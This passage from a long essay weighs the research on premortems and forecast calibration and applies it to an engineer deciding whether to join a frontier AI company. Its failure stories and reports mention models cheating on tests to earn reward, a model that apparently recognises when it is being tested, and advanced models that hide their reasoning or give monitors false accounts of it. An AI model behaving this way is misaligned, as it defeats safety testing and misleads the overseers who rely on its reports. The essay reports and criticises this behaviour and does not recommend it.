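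Their study plans followed the same pattern. The researchers combined how early students expected to finish studying and how long they would study into one figure, in days. A month before the exam, students who made no list predicted 4.4 days, whereas those asked just before it reported 0.3. Students who listed three ways to do badly predicted 1.1, much closer to what students actually did, but those who listed twelve still predicted 4.5.

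These findings are tentative. The exam study split its students among fifteen combinations of list and timing, leaving only about fifteen people in each. Sanna and Schwarz worked on both the war and exam experiments. None of the students did a premortem, because they listed things that might lead to a bad grade without assuming they had received one. Still, the engineer will have to stop assuming failure at some point and decide how likely it is. If she struggled to write the last few stories, she could take that as a sign that joining is safe.

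Murphyjitsu has a similar weakness. She is supposed to stop once she would be shocked to see the plan fail, but after five or six rounds she may be tired of inventing failures and mistake that for shock.

### How many failure stories to ask for

Three stories for each option is a sensible number. The experiments compared short lists of two or three with long ones of ten or twelve, so we don't know where in between the effect starts. If the effect isn't real, a limit of three does little harm as long as the engineer can still add ideas later. She can write three stories about joining and three about declining, record how likely she thinks each decision is to turn out badly, and then continue for as long as new causes occur to her. If she becomes more confident as the writing gets harder, she has reason to distrust that added confidence.

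The list of possible successes should be as long as the list of possible failures. In the exam study, students who tried to list twelve ways to do well a month before the exam saw their confidence fall to 7.0, about the same as those who listed three ways to do badly. Someone who wants the job could therefore reassure herself by struggling to list twelve ways it could go badly and then easily listing three ways it could go well. Someone who wants to refuse it could do the opposite. Either person would seem to have thoroughly examined the side she disagrees with.

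*Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports another pair of studies, in which participants listed 4 or 12 other ways that a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have ended. Listing 12 backfired again, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend reversed. The engineer has good reason to explain her own difficulty the same way, because she has never worked at the company. If she runs out of ways it could misuse her testing systems, that is better evidence of how little she knows about the company than of what it would do.

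She can get a longer list without the strain by asking other people. If six friends each write down the first five causes they think of, they will produce thirty, minus duplicates, and nobody has to struggle for a twelfth. Klein's version also sets no quota.

A language model could write thirty stories of failure in seconds, but Product on Purpose points out that the evidence for premortems comes from people working without AI. Getting that many stories without effort might make failure seem more likely than it is. Researchers have started giving models similar exercises. *InvThink* (2025) has a model list specific harms, their consequences and ways to limit them before it answers, partly to test whether naming failures helps more than general deliberation does. Experiments with people have not settled a similar question.

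*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) uses a premortem prompt that has a model suppose the consensus forecast on a question was badly wrong, first too high and then too low, and work out each time which assumption was false and what evidence people ignored. The engineer could do the same with her 90 percent. She would first suppose that joining did harm and explain why she should have seen it coming. Then she would suppose that it did so much good that even 90 percent was too cautious, and explain what she had been too worried to notice.

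## Whether premortems reduce overconfidence

The engineer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that joining would do more good than harm, and she hopes a premortem will bring that number closer to the truth. Researchers have usually measured only whether a premortem makes people less confident in a plan, and experiments since 2010 have consistently shown that it does. It is much less clear whether it makes their confidence more accurate.

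### An epidemic plan

Klein helped run one of the first experiments. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, had 178 people evaluate a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. According to Collins, the participants were students and the plan was for a lockdown. Some wrote a critique of the plan, some listed its pros and cons, some listed only its cons, some did a premortem, and the rest served as a baseline. They rated several times during the experiment how confident they were that the plan would succeed.

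Both kinds of list reduced confidence more than the baseline condition did, and the premortem reduced it most. Collins puts its effect at about twice that of either list. The comparison with the cons-only list is the most informative because those students also looked only for faults, but without having to assume that the plan had failed. If a premortem worked only by directing attention to problems, the two groups should have ended up about equally confident.

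The study had five conditions, though, with only about 36 students in each. They were judging a single plan, which they hadn't written and wouldn't have to carry out. Klein was also testing his own technique, and the students could probably guess what the researchers expected. Someone who has just spent several minutes explaining why a plan failed will find it awkward to say she is as confident in it as before.

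The students then wrote solutions to the problems they had found, and their confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group. This may be a good sign, since a plan with fewer faults deserves more confidence. But that group's confidence had also fallen the most, so it had the most room to recover, and nobody tested whether the solutions would have worked.

The same thing could happen to the engineer. Suppose her confidence falls from 90 percent to 70 after she writes her failure stories, then returns to 88 when she thinks of two repairs: asking for a written publication rule and for a month reserved for writing. These repairs address the risk that her methods stay secret. If most of the original drop came from the possibility that her testing systems speed up the whole industry, the repairs don't address it, and most of the recovery is a mistake. She can catch this by writing down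 her confidence at three points (before the stories, after the stories and after the repairs) and noting which repair is supposed to justify each part of the rise.

### A password deadline and a field course

Keysor and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller plan. They asked 53 students to imagine that their university's IT department had emailed them about a possible security breach and given them five days to change their passwords or lose network access. On a scale from 0 to 100, the students rated their confidence that this plan would succeed. Some then imagined that it had failed completely, others imagined that it had succeeded completely, and both groups gave reasons. A control group did an unrelated task. All the students then rated their confidence again.

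Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two. The researchers report F(2, 51) = 4.02 and p = 0.024, so differences this large would occur about 2.4 percent of the time if the three tasks had the same effect. They also report an effect of 0.81 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions, but each task had only about 18 students, and small experiments that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. Only the premortem group differed from the control group, so explaining a success did not noticeably raise confidence.

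In a second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or with a stage of group discussion. Keysor and colleagues had expected the groups to lose more confidence, but they found no significant difference. The figures printed for this comparison, F(1, 42) = 0.85 and p = 0.772, can't both be right. An F of 0.85 would give a p of about 0.36, while a p of 0.772 would fit an F of 0.085, so somebody probably misplaced a decimal point. Neither p-value is significant, but with just over twenty people in each condition, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. This gives the engineer no evidence that working alone would spoil the effect on her confidence, though she would still go without her friends' knowledge.

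Nobody carried out the plans in these two experiments, so neither could show whether a premortem makes a plan work better. *Premortem light* (2016) describes an experiment in which people carried out their plans. Forty-eight members of the officer training corps at Michigan Technological University attempted six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a short version of the premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans and fewer errors, and they were less likely to get stuck on one approach. They took no more time overall. Because each team used both methods, the result can't be due to stronger teams happening to use the premortem.

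Laboratory experiments at the same university then compared the premortem with imagining a worst case. In one, 72 people produced about as many reasons and solutions with either method. In another, 82 people gave more reasons with the premortem. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of problems, so it may be worth trying both on the same decision.

The cadets' result suggests that a premortem can improve a plan, but the cadets could change their plans minutes before trying them and saw at once whether the changes helped. They also had to attempt every challenge, so the experiment couldn't show whether a premortem helps people recognise a challenge they should refuse. If the engineer joins the company, a premortem on her first year there would resemble the cadets' exercise much more closely than a premortem on whether to join would.

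### Blaming outside causes

The largest set of experiments on premortems also produced the least favorable results for the method. Gandhi and colleagues recruited 2,345 participants. In the three main studies, 937 people predicted basketball playoff results, 708 made fantasy football predictions and 615 set themselves health goals. The other 85 solved anagrams in a pilot. Participants could earn money for good results in everything except the health study. Gandhi and colleagues published a version of the work in the Academy of Management's 2022 proceedings.

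Participants first made a prediction or set a goal. Each study then compared three of four conditions: a premortem, a preparade (imagining success), a "preflection" (imagining the outcome without any hint about whether it was good or bad), and a control with no exercise. Everyone then had a chance to improve their result, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction, and said how confident they were. In the anagram pilot, the confidence question came before the chance to improve.

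People were less confident after a premortem, most clearly when compared with people who had imagined success. That comparison can overstate how much a premortem lowers confidence, because imagining success may raise confidence in the other group. The engineer wants to know how a premortem would change her present 90 percent confidence, so the control group that did nothing is a better comparison for her.

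The confidence questions also limit how far the result applies to her. Depending on the study, participants rated how well they would do from 0 to 10, predicted which quarter of the field they would finish in, or guessed how many of 20 anagrams they would solve. These measures can detect overestimation and overplacement, but her 90 percent may be a case of overprecision, which a premortem might affect differently.

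Gandhi and colleagues think premortems should not be judged only by their effect on confidence. They call the habit of blaming imagined failures on outside causes "self-serving attribution" because it protects people's self-image. They caution against adopting a method to correct one bias without checking whether it worsens another.

This would be a nuisance for most business projects, but it is more serious for someone who wants a job and suspects that taking it might be wrong. To take it comfortably, she has to feel that she has thought about the risks and that she wouldn't be to blame if they came true. A premortem could give her both feelings. She writes three failure stories in which only other people do anything wrong. Her confidence drops to 75 percent, which feels suitably humble, and she accepts the job. Two years later the training teams have taken over her testing systems, and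 she has already written an explanation that leaves out her own part.

She can't fix this by banning outside causes, because competition between AI companies is outside her control and may well be the most important reason her work would do harm. She does control whether to rely on the company's promises and whether to stay once it has broken one. So she could end each failure story with a sentence that starts "Before I accepted, I already knew that" or "I could have found out that". A story about a broken promise might end with her admitting that the promise was never in writing and that she hadn't asked why. If she can't finish the sentence honestly, the failure in that story may really be bad luck. Someone who turns the job down can end his stories the same way.

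### When lower confidence is more accurate

Whether a drop in confidence is an improvement depends on where the truth lies. The Brier score, the squared error that Friedman used to grade the NATO officials, makes this precise. Suppose someone gives an event a probability p and its true chance is q. With probability q it happens, and the score is (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². The expected score is therefore

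q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right depends only on how unpredictable the event is, so no forecaster can reduce it. The second term is the penalty for misjudging the chance. It is zero when p equals q, and it grows equally whether p is too high or too low.

Take a person whose confidence falls from 80 to 65 percent after a premortem. Lower scores are better.

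| True chance of success | Expected score at 80 percent | Expected score at 65 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 65 percent | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 80 percent | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The premortem makes this person's forecast more accurate if the true chance is below 72.5 percent, halfway between the two forecasts, and less accurate if it is above that. Veinott and colleagues could not tell which had happened to their students, because nobody could find out the epidemic plan's true chance of success. They showed that a premortem lowers confidence, and they called it a useful tool against overconfidence, assuming that people start out too confident.

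That is often a fair assumption. Almost all of Friedman's officials would have scored better if they had been less sure of everything, and people like that gain from any exercise that makes them more cautious, even if they learn nothing from it. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* reviews methods that ask people to consider the opposite of what they believe, and describes two ways these might work. People may settle on an answer between their first opinion and the alternative, or thinking about alternatives may make them feel uncertain, so that they pick an answer near the middle. Neither requires them to understand the question any better.

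A premortem on joining makes people expect failure more, even those who already doubted it would go well. The engineer's friend, who gives joining only a 20 percent chance of doing more good than harm, might drop to 10 percent after imagining how it went wrong. If the true chance is above 15 percent, his new estimate is further from it. To test his own opinion, he needs to imagine that he refused such a job and that refusing was a mistake.

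To find out whether a method improves calibration, researchers need to ask people for probabilities on questions that have answers, then check the answers. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) is an example. In that experiment, 300 Americans could each win a $4 bonus, with a chance of winning equal to 1 minus their average Brier score in the last phase. People who are paid this way do best by stating what they really believe. None of the confidence experiments with premortems graded people like this.

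### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

A less flattering explanation for why premortems lower confidence is that imagining a failure makes people believe in it more. Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after explaining or imagining it. He argued that this happens because they temporarily treat the possibility as a fact and ask how well it would account for the evidence. Doing so changes how they see the problem, judge evidence and look for information, which makes them give less weight to other possibilities. On his account, any task that has people treat a claim as true is enough to make them believe it more. Tešić and Hahn more recently described the link between explaining an event and believing in it as a consistent finding, and noted that simple explanations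 are among the more persuasive ones.

A premortem is this kind of task. If Koehler is right, the engineer could become less confident about joining just because she spent an evening assuming the decision had failed, even if she thought of nothing new. An evening spent assuming it had succeeded could likewise make her more confident.

The premortem experiments offer a rough test of this explanation. If explaining any outcome makes it seem more likely, then imagining success should raise confidence about as much as imagining failure lowers it. But in the password experiment, the students who explained a success ended up with confidence close to the control group's. That doesn't rule out Koehler's account. People who read a plan probably assume it will work unless something makes them doubt it, so explaining why it worked may only lead them to repeat that assumption. The experiment was also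 too small to detect a modest rise in confidence.

The epidemic experiment is more helpful. Students who listed only cons lost some confidence without assuming that the plan had failed, so finding faults seems to matter by itself. The premortem lowered confidence about twice as much, and the extra drop could come from finding better faults or from the effect Koehler describes. The researchers gave the certainty of failure as one of their two explanations, and Koehler's theory would also attribute the drop to that certainty. Confidence ratings alone can't distinguish better faults from Koehler's effect, because either would lower them.

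The engineer can test how much the exercise itself shifts her estimate by imagining success as well as failure. She writes her failure stories one evening and records her probability of success, then writes success stories a few days later and records it again. If she says 70 percent the first time and 93 the second, most of the difference must come from which exercise she did last, because she learned little about the company in between. She shouldn't then make a decision that depends on whether the right number is 75 or 85. If she says 72 and 76, she has better reason to think her failure stories contained something she had overlooked.

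If she phones people at the company just after writing about failure, she will tend to ask about broken promises, and if she phones just after writing about success, she will tend to ask what the team has achieved. It would be safer to write both sets of questions in advance and ask everyone all of them.

### Predictions that researchers could check

Some experiments have compared people's predictions with what happened. Participants listed reasons why they might fail. These weren't full premortems, because participants didn't assume they had already failed.

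The idea came partly from research using quiz questions. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) discuss earlier studies in which people who said they were absolutely certain of an answer were wrong about 20 percent of the time, even though they were willing to bet money on their answers. Koriat and colleagues had people write down reasons against their chosen answer, which made their confidence more realistic.

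In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) tried the same approach on lawyers with real cases. They asked litigators across the United States to pick a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months, name the minimum result that would count as a win, and give the probability of achieving at least that. Some of the lawyers, chosen at random, first had to list reasons why they might fall short. After the cases ended, the researchers interviewed the lawyers again and compared the outcomes of 481 cases with the original goals.

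On average the lawyers gave themselves a 64 percent chance, and 57 percent of them met their goals. The errors were larger among the most and least confident lawyers. Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75 percent gave an average of 81 percent and succeeded 63 percent of the time. The 65 lawyers who put their chances at 45 percent or below gave an average of 27 percent and succeeded about 48 percent of the time. A method that lowered everybody's confidence would have made this last group's estimates even less accurate, while improving those of the highly confident group. Lawyers with more than ten years of practice were just as overconfident as the rest.

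Listing reasons for failure didn't help. The 212 lawyers who did it first were on average exactly as confident as the 269 who didn't, at 64.3 percent, and among lawyers who gave more than 60 percent, both groups were overconfident. The only apparent benefit was that the least hopeful lawyers who had listed reasons were not significantly underconfident. But there were only 27 of them, too few for the lack of a significant difference to mean much.

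Listing faults lowered the confidence of students judging an epidemic plan but not that of lawyers judging their own cases. The lawyers had a stake in the outcome, were used to sounding confident in their work, and had already committed to a side, which may explain the difference. Eighteen of the lawyers asked for reasons their case might go badly wouldn't give even one. The reasons the others gave were mostly about the facts of the case, the judge or jury, the witnesses or the client. Only 3.2 percent of the first reasons they named concerned a lawyer's skill, preparation or experience, including the opposing lawyer's. Gandhi and colleagues later found a similar reluctance among people predicting basketball games.

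The engineer's position is more like the lawyers' than the students', because she leans towards one answer and the decision is about her own life. A premortem is stronger than the lawyers' exercise because it has her assume the failure has happened, which roughly doubled the effect in the epidemic experiment. Nobody knows whether that would have been enough to affect the lawyers.

In the interviews, the researchers didn't remind the lawyers of the goals they had set, and 66 percent said they had met them, although only 57 percent had. Of the 208 who had fallen short, two thirds were pleased with the outcome anyway. If the engineer joins without writing down what she hopes to achieve, she will probably believe in three years that she has achieved it, even if she hasn't.

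The most relevant study with known outcomes had a better result. In 1985 the psychologist Stephen Hoch had business students predict how their job searches would turn out and compared the predictions with what happened. The students were too optimistic. Those who first wrote down reasons why a hoped-for event might not happen made more accurate predictions. Writing down reasons why it would happen made little difference, probably because the students had already thought of them. Hanson later adapted the method to students' performance in assessments, with a small sample from a single programme.

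Hoch's students were predicting whether they would get what they wanted from their own job searches, so his study is closer to the engineer's situation than the studies of epidemic plans or basketball. But the students could see the outcome within months. The engineer already has her offer, and her 90 percent estimate is about how her work will affect other people. Hoch's results are a reason to use the exercise for the parts of her decision that resemble a job search, such as whether she will get the role she was promised or be able to leave for a better one.

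Becoming less hopeful might also have drawbacks. Kaniel, Massey and Robinson (2010), in *The Importance of Being an Optimist*, followed business students through their job searches and found that optimists did significantly better than pessimists with similar skills. But they studied optimism as a lasting personality trait, which one evening of imagining failure is unlikely to change. The benefits they measured also went to the optimists themselves, and an optimistic engineer might do well in a job that made everyone else less safe.

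*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested whether various prompts made language models' forecasts more accurate, including one that combined hypothetical scenarios with a premortem. That prompt's average score was 0.004 better than the control prompt's, a difference far from significant (p = 0.48). After the researchers corrected for the number of prompts tested, no other prompt made a reliable difference either. The models were much weaker than current ones, and a model has no salary to give it a motive to rationalise, so the result is little evidence of what a premortem would do for a person. But it does give the engineer a reason not to trust a model's forecast more just because she had it imagine failure first.

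Nobody appears to have tested premortems on a career choice with serious moral stakes for other people. Such a test would be hard to design, because researchers would have to find out which choices had done more harm than good. An engineer deciding whether to work on frontier AI therefore has to extrapolate from studies of students, cadets, lawyers and sports fans.

She can run a small test on herself, however. Whether joining will do more good than harm will never get a clear answer, but she can make narrower predictions that will. Before her premortem she might estimate the chance that outside groups will be using her testing methods within a year, that the training teams will account for more than half of the systems' use, and that she will still have the job she was hired for. She estimates them all again afterwards and keeps both lists to score later. Suppose she gives the first prediction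 80 percent before the premortem and 60 percent after. If outside groups do use her methods, her Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.04 before and 0.16 after, so the premortem made her estimate less accurate. If they don't, the scores are 0.64 and 0.36, so it made her estimate more accurate.

One prediction proves nothing, and even ten would be weak evidence. But she could start before she joins, by using her two weeks to make the same kind of before-and-after estimates about things she will soon find out, such as whether the company will put its publication rule in writing or whether a current employee will describe the work as the recruiter did.

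## Describing how a job at a frontier AI company turned out badly

The engineer first has to decide what would count as the job turning out badly. Klein can just announce that a project has failed, because a software team usually knows what failure would look like. MITRE's *Premortem Tool* (2018), a worksheet for project teams, is a useful model because people describe the failure in detail before they list causes. They imagine themselves two years in the future and answer "How will we know we failed?"

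Joining could turn out badly for the world, for the engineer's integrity or for her career. It would be bad for the world if it left the risk of serious harm from AI higher than if she had gone to the nonprofit. Her work could raise that risk even if nothing terrible has happened by 2028, just as someone who drives home drunk endangers people even if he hits nobody. A catastrophe wouldn't prove that she chose badly, since it might have been more likely without her.

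The job was bad for an employee's integrity if she did or kept quiet about something she would have refused to accept on the day she signed. It was bad for her career if she lost her job, her reputation or the chance to move to work she wanted more. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of someone who has worked at a frontier company, especially if she still owns shares in it.

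A job's effect on someone's career can differ from its effect on the world. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes a job that went well by ordinary standards. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. He quit after less than two years, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom believes they lost their jobs for putting safety first. In a premortem that considered only careers, Zarkesh's job would count as a success and the three researchers' jobs as failures.

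The engineer can set the date at December 2028 and write down what she might see by then.

| Joining was bad for | What she might observe by December 2028 |
|---|---|
| The world | The training teams run most of the jobs on her testing systems, and no test result has ever changed a launch |
| Her integrity | She has approved a safety summary that she thought was misleading |
| Her career | She no longer does the work she joined to do, and the nonprofit wouldn't hire her now |

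She should fill in the top row first, because it is the easiest to neglect. The observations are only clues. If none of her test results has changed a launch, for example, the company may be ignoring them, or its models may have been safe enough to pass.

MITRE also recommends extreme language and worst-case scenarios. That may help a cautious project team, but the engineer would learn nothing about her own job from "by 2028 AI had killed everyone". She will learn more from a failure that she could have noticed in her own work.

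### Giving herself a part in each story

It is easy to end any of these stories by saying that the race between companies forced the outcome, and people inside the industry give that explanation themselves. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Jacob Coxon's resignation post, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), described Anthropic's staff as locked in a race because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He ended by asking researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

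The race may well be the largest cause in every story, but the engineer can't change it by turning down one job or taking another. People explaining an imagined failure tend to blame outside causes, so she needs a rule against stopping there. MITRE's worksheet has separate questions for what "we" did, what "we" failed to do and what others did. She can require at least one answer about what she did or failed to do.

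She can test that answer by deleting it. If the story ends the same way without it, she hasn't found her part yet.

### Story A: her work mainly sped up capabilities

It is December 2028, and the training teams run four fifths of the jobs on the engineer's testing systems. When she arrived, a full round of safety tests took nine days. She cut it to six hours, which pleased everyone. In her fourth month, the head of a training team asked whether he could use the systems to compare versions of a model overnight. She agreed because it took only an afternoon to set up and she wanted allies. A year later, his team was training models on her tests as well as measuring them. The company moved the release of its next model forward by several weeks, but the safety researchers had no more time than before to study the results. She looked at the usage figures every month and never raised them with anyone.

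The company could realistically go from measuring its models with the engineer's safety tests to training on them. In reinforcement learning, as Mills explains, models learn by trial and error and receive rewards for passing tests. As they become more capable, they get better at earning the reward by cheating. A model trained on the safety tests might therefore learn to pass them without becoming any safer. The tests would then have sped up the company's work and become less useful for measuring safety.

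Zarkesh is the closest real parallel, since he also led a team that built systems for other researchers. He believes the company has significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier itself, by helping China through distillation (training one model on another's answers), and by pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. He doesn't say how his own team's work affected the pace of AI. He also doesn't estimate how much time was lost to the company's acceleration, which would be hard for anyone to do.

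Nolan reported that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic deny any inherent conflict between safety and capability, because more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend most of the time, though they can do more damage when they don't. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that the company had delayed the main training of a recent model to improve security. If a company is holding a model back for a reason like that, faster test results won't bring the launch forward.

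80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who thought one engineer would speed up AI development very little. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, in 2021, so one more would increase the number by 1/6,000. 80,000 Hours is wary of such arguments because people can use them to justify unethical actions. The calculation also leaves out the people who use what the engineer builds. If her systems save 300 capabilities researchers 2 percent of their time, that is worth six extra researchers (300 × 0.02). If they save 40 safety researchers 10 percent, that is worth four. She would then have to weigh the good each extra safety researcher does against the harm each extra capabilities researcher does.

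80,000 Hours also reported in 2024 that people generally saw work after a model's main training as less likely to speed up progress towards transformative AI than making models larger. The engineer can't rely on this now, because reinforcement learning usually comes after the main training, and Mills names it as one of the techniques behind the recent rapid improvements.

In this story, the engineer contributed to the bad outcome by giving the training team access to the systems and then ignoring the figures. But a director might have ordered her to share the systems a month later anyway. In that case, her mistake was accepting the job without asking who would control access to them. The revised story is more useful to her now because she can still ask that question before she accepts.

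### Story B: the company ignored her safety work or used it for reassurance

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company publicly promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said that it never got close to that share. Senior managers also routinely rejected the team's requests for extra computing power between quarterly budget meetings.

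One of these people told Kahn that nobody had defined the promise clearly. It might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing while it existed and still claimed to be on schedule.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Most thought it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, had voted to remove Altman and never returned to work. These sources said that without Sutskever, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortages had existed from the start.

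OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. When Jan Leike, the other leader, resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him publicly and agreed that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to emphasize testing the models under development much more than theorizing about future ones. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

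The engineer would build tests for current models, the kind of safety work Altman and Brockman said they preferred. A company with their priorities might give her all the computing power she needs. The greater danger for her is that the company would use her results to reassure people.

In her story, it is December 2028 and the company has run her tests before each of its last five launches. That spring a new model passed 97 percent of them. Her group suspected that the model could tell when it was taking a test, and she wrote two pages explaining why the score might mean very little. The communications staff cut this to one sentence. Her manager asked her to approve the summary by the end of the day, and she did. The company put the 97 percent score in its launch announcement, and a senator later quoted it in a speech against a bill that would have required outside testing.

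Some of this has precedents. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a false account of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish about the risks. OpenAI didn't comment on that. Several employees of frontier companies also told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, although OpenAI and Anthropic say they are prepared to let safety slow them down.

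The company in this story may have done nothing dishonest. It launched a model that passed its tests, which is a normal use of tests, and the summary included a caveat. But the engineer knew the number was misleading and put her name to it. Before joining, she could have asked which results would delay a launch, who would decide, and whether a launch had ever been delayed for that reason. If the answers were as vague as the promise of 20 percent, she could have asked for them in writing.

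### Speaking up and staying quiet

The engineer could instead have refused to approve the summary or told an outside evaluator about the problem. The recent dismissals at OpenAI give her a reason to consider what would happen if she did either.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) covered the firing of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak said his managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI models, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes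 OpenAI fired them for prioritising safety over its near-term interests. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't judge this dispute, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the three researchers mishandled, and the researchers have an interest in defending themselves. The researchers also feared that the way people talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right, because colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it and so have a reason to say less.

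Employees who speak up don't always lose their jobs. Marks and Hubinger kept theirs after publicly backing Coxon, but they are senior and work at a different company, so a new engineer might not have the same freedom.

In a failure story about silence, the engineer notices that a model recognises her tests, and she wants to tell the outside evaluators. She remembers the dismissals, so she asks the legal department first. It takes four months to answer, and by then the company has launched the model. She should have asked during her first week, when the question would have seemed routine, what she was allowed to share with evaluators and who had to approve it.

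### Story C: her views drifted and she stayed too long

The engineer would find this failure the hardest to recognise. If her views have changed by December 2028, she will judge the job by her new views and may think it has gone very well. She therefore has to write this story from her current point of view.

In it, she spends her first year arguing with colleagues about whether the company is moving too fast. In her second year she argues less, since she has heard all the replies and likes the people who make them. She buys a house she can afford only on her new salary. She used to have dinner every month with two friends from the nonprofit, but she cancels so often that they stop suggesting dates. In August 2028 the company drops its rule against training models on her safety tests because a rival has no such rule. In 2026 she would have resigned over this. Now she explains to her sister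 why it was the responsible decision, and she stays because she will receive half of her shares over the next two years.

Zarkesh describes a similar change in himself. He writes that he didn't appreciate how motivated his reasoning was until he had left Anthropic, even though he was already questioning the company's effect on the world. He thinks that people who see themselves as altruistic find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and that at Anthropic they could avoid this discomfort by distrusting other companies. They could reason that Anthropic had to stay ahead because nobody else would build AI responsibly. As he saw competitors come to share many of Anthropic's concerns, he found it harder to dismiss the possibility that his own work was harmful.

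He sees a similar process in the company's strategy. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and over time it came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. It has also removed a commitment to unilaterally pause capabilities progress under certain conditions. An employee might find each change reasonable when it was announced and still end up supporting a strategy she would never have agreed to at the start.

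Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit. He says it has published valuable safety research, given outside evaluators a place inside the company, delayed its next large training run, and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. He recognises that a company near the front can influence the rest of the industry.

His letter can't show which of his opinions was biased. In the three months after he left, he had hundreds of conversations with journalists, employees of other AI companies and people in AI safety. If colleagues at Anthropic could influence him without good arguments, these people could too. 80,000 Hours also points out that colleagues may change someone's mind for good reasons, so the engineer shouldn't count every change of opinion as a failure. She could ask whether she can name the fact or argument that changed her mind, and whether it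 would have convinced her in 2026.

In this story, her own mistakes were canceling the dinners and buying a house that made it hard to leave. 80,000 Hours advises employees to avoid a life in which everyone they talk to depends financially on the company's success. The MITRE worksheet also includes the questions "Who knew we'd fail?" and "Who is surprised we failed?" If the engineer can already name a friend who would not be surprised, she could ask that friend why.

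A sudden change is easier to react to than a gradual one. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026, after two years there, because it had introduced advertisements in ChatGPT. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she didn't object to advertising itself but thought the company was moving in the wrong direction. Leike, by contrast, wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time" before reaching a breaking point. Fortune reported that in 2025 several former employees accused OpenAI in a court filing of betraying the mission that had attracted them. People who join for a mission may not notice that it has changed until it is too late to do much about it.

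### A changed role and better work elsewhere

The engineer might also end up in a different job. OpenAI reassigned everyone left on the Superalignment team when it closed the team, and 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for safety roles to try out for other roles. In the engineer's version, the company merges her group with a training team after a year. Her new manager tells her the change is temporary, and she never asks when it will end.

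Or her work at the company might be mildly useful while she could have done far more good elsewhere. This is easy to miss because nothing goes wrong. Government institutes that test AI have trouble recruiting because they can't match the companies' pay, so a good engineer might make more difference there. In this story, she made the mistake of comparing the company only with the nonprofit that had already offered her a job.

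### People who think the job did good

For her success stories, the engineer can look for people who are glad they worked at a frontier company. Mrinank Sharma led a safety research team at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026. According to Global News, he wrote in a letter he posted that he had achieved all he had hoped to there and was proud of his efforts. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* lists some of the results, such as research into why AI models flatter their users, defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and one of the first safety cases (a structured argument that a system is safe). But Sharma wrote that living up to one's values had often been difficult there. He seems to have thought that his job did good and that it was time to leave.

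Leike likewise didn't tell everyone to follow him out of OpenAI, and he told those who stayed that he believed they could bring about the cultural change the company needed. Others, such as Carlsmith, have recently chosen to join frontier AI companies. Hubinger and Marks have stayed at Anthropic, although that alone doesn't show that staying does good.

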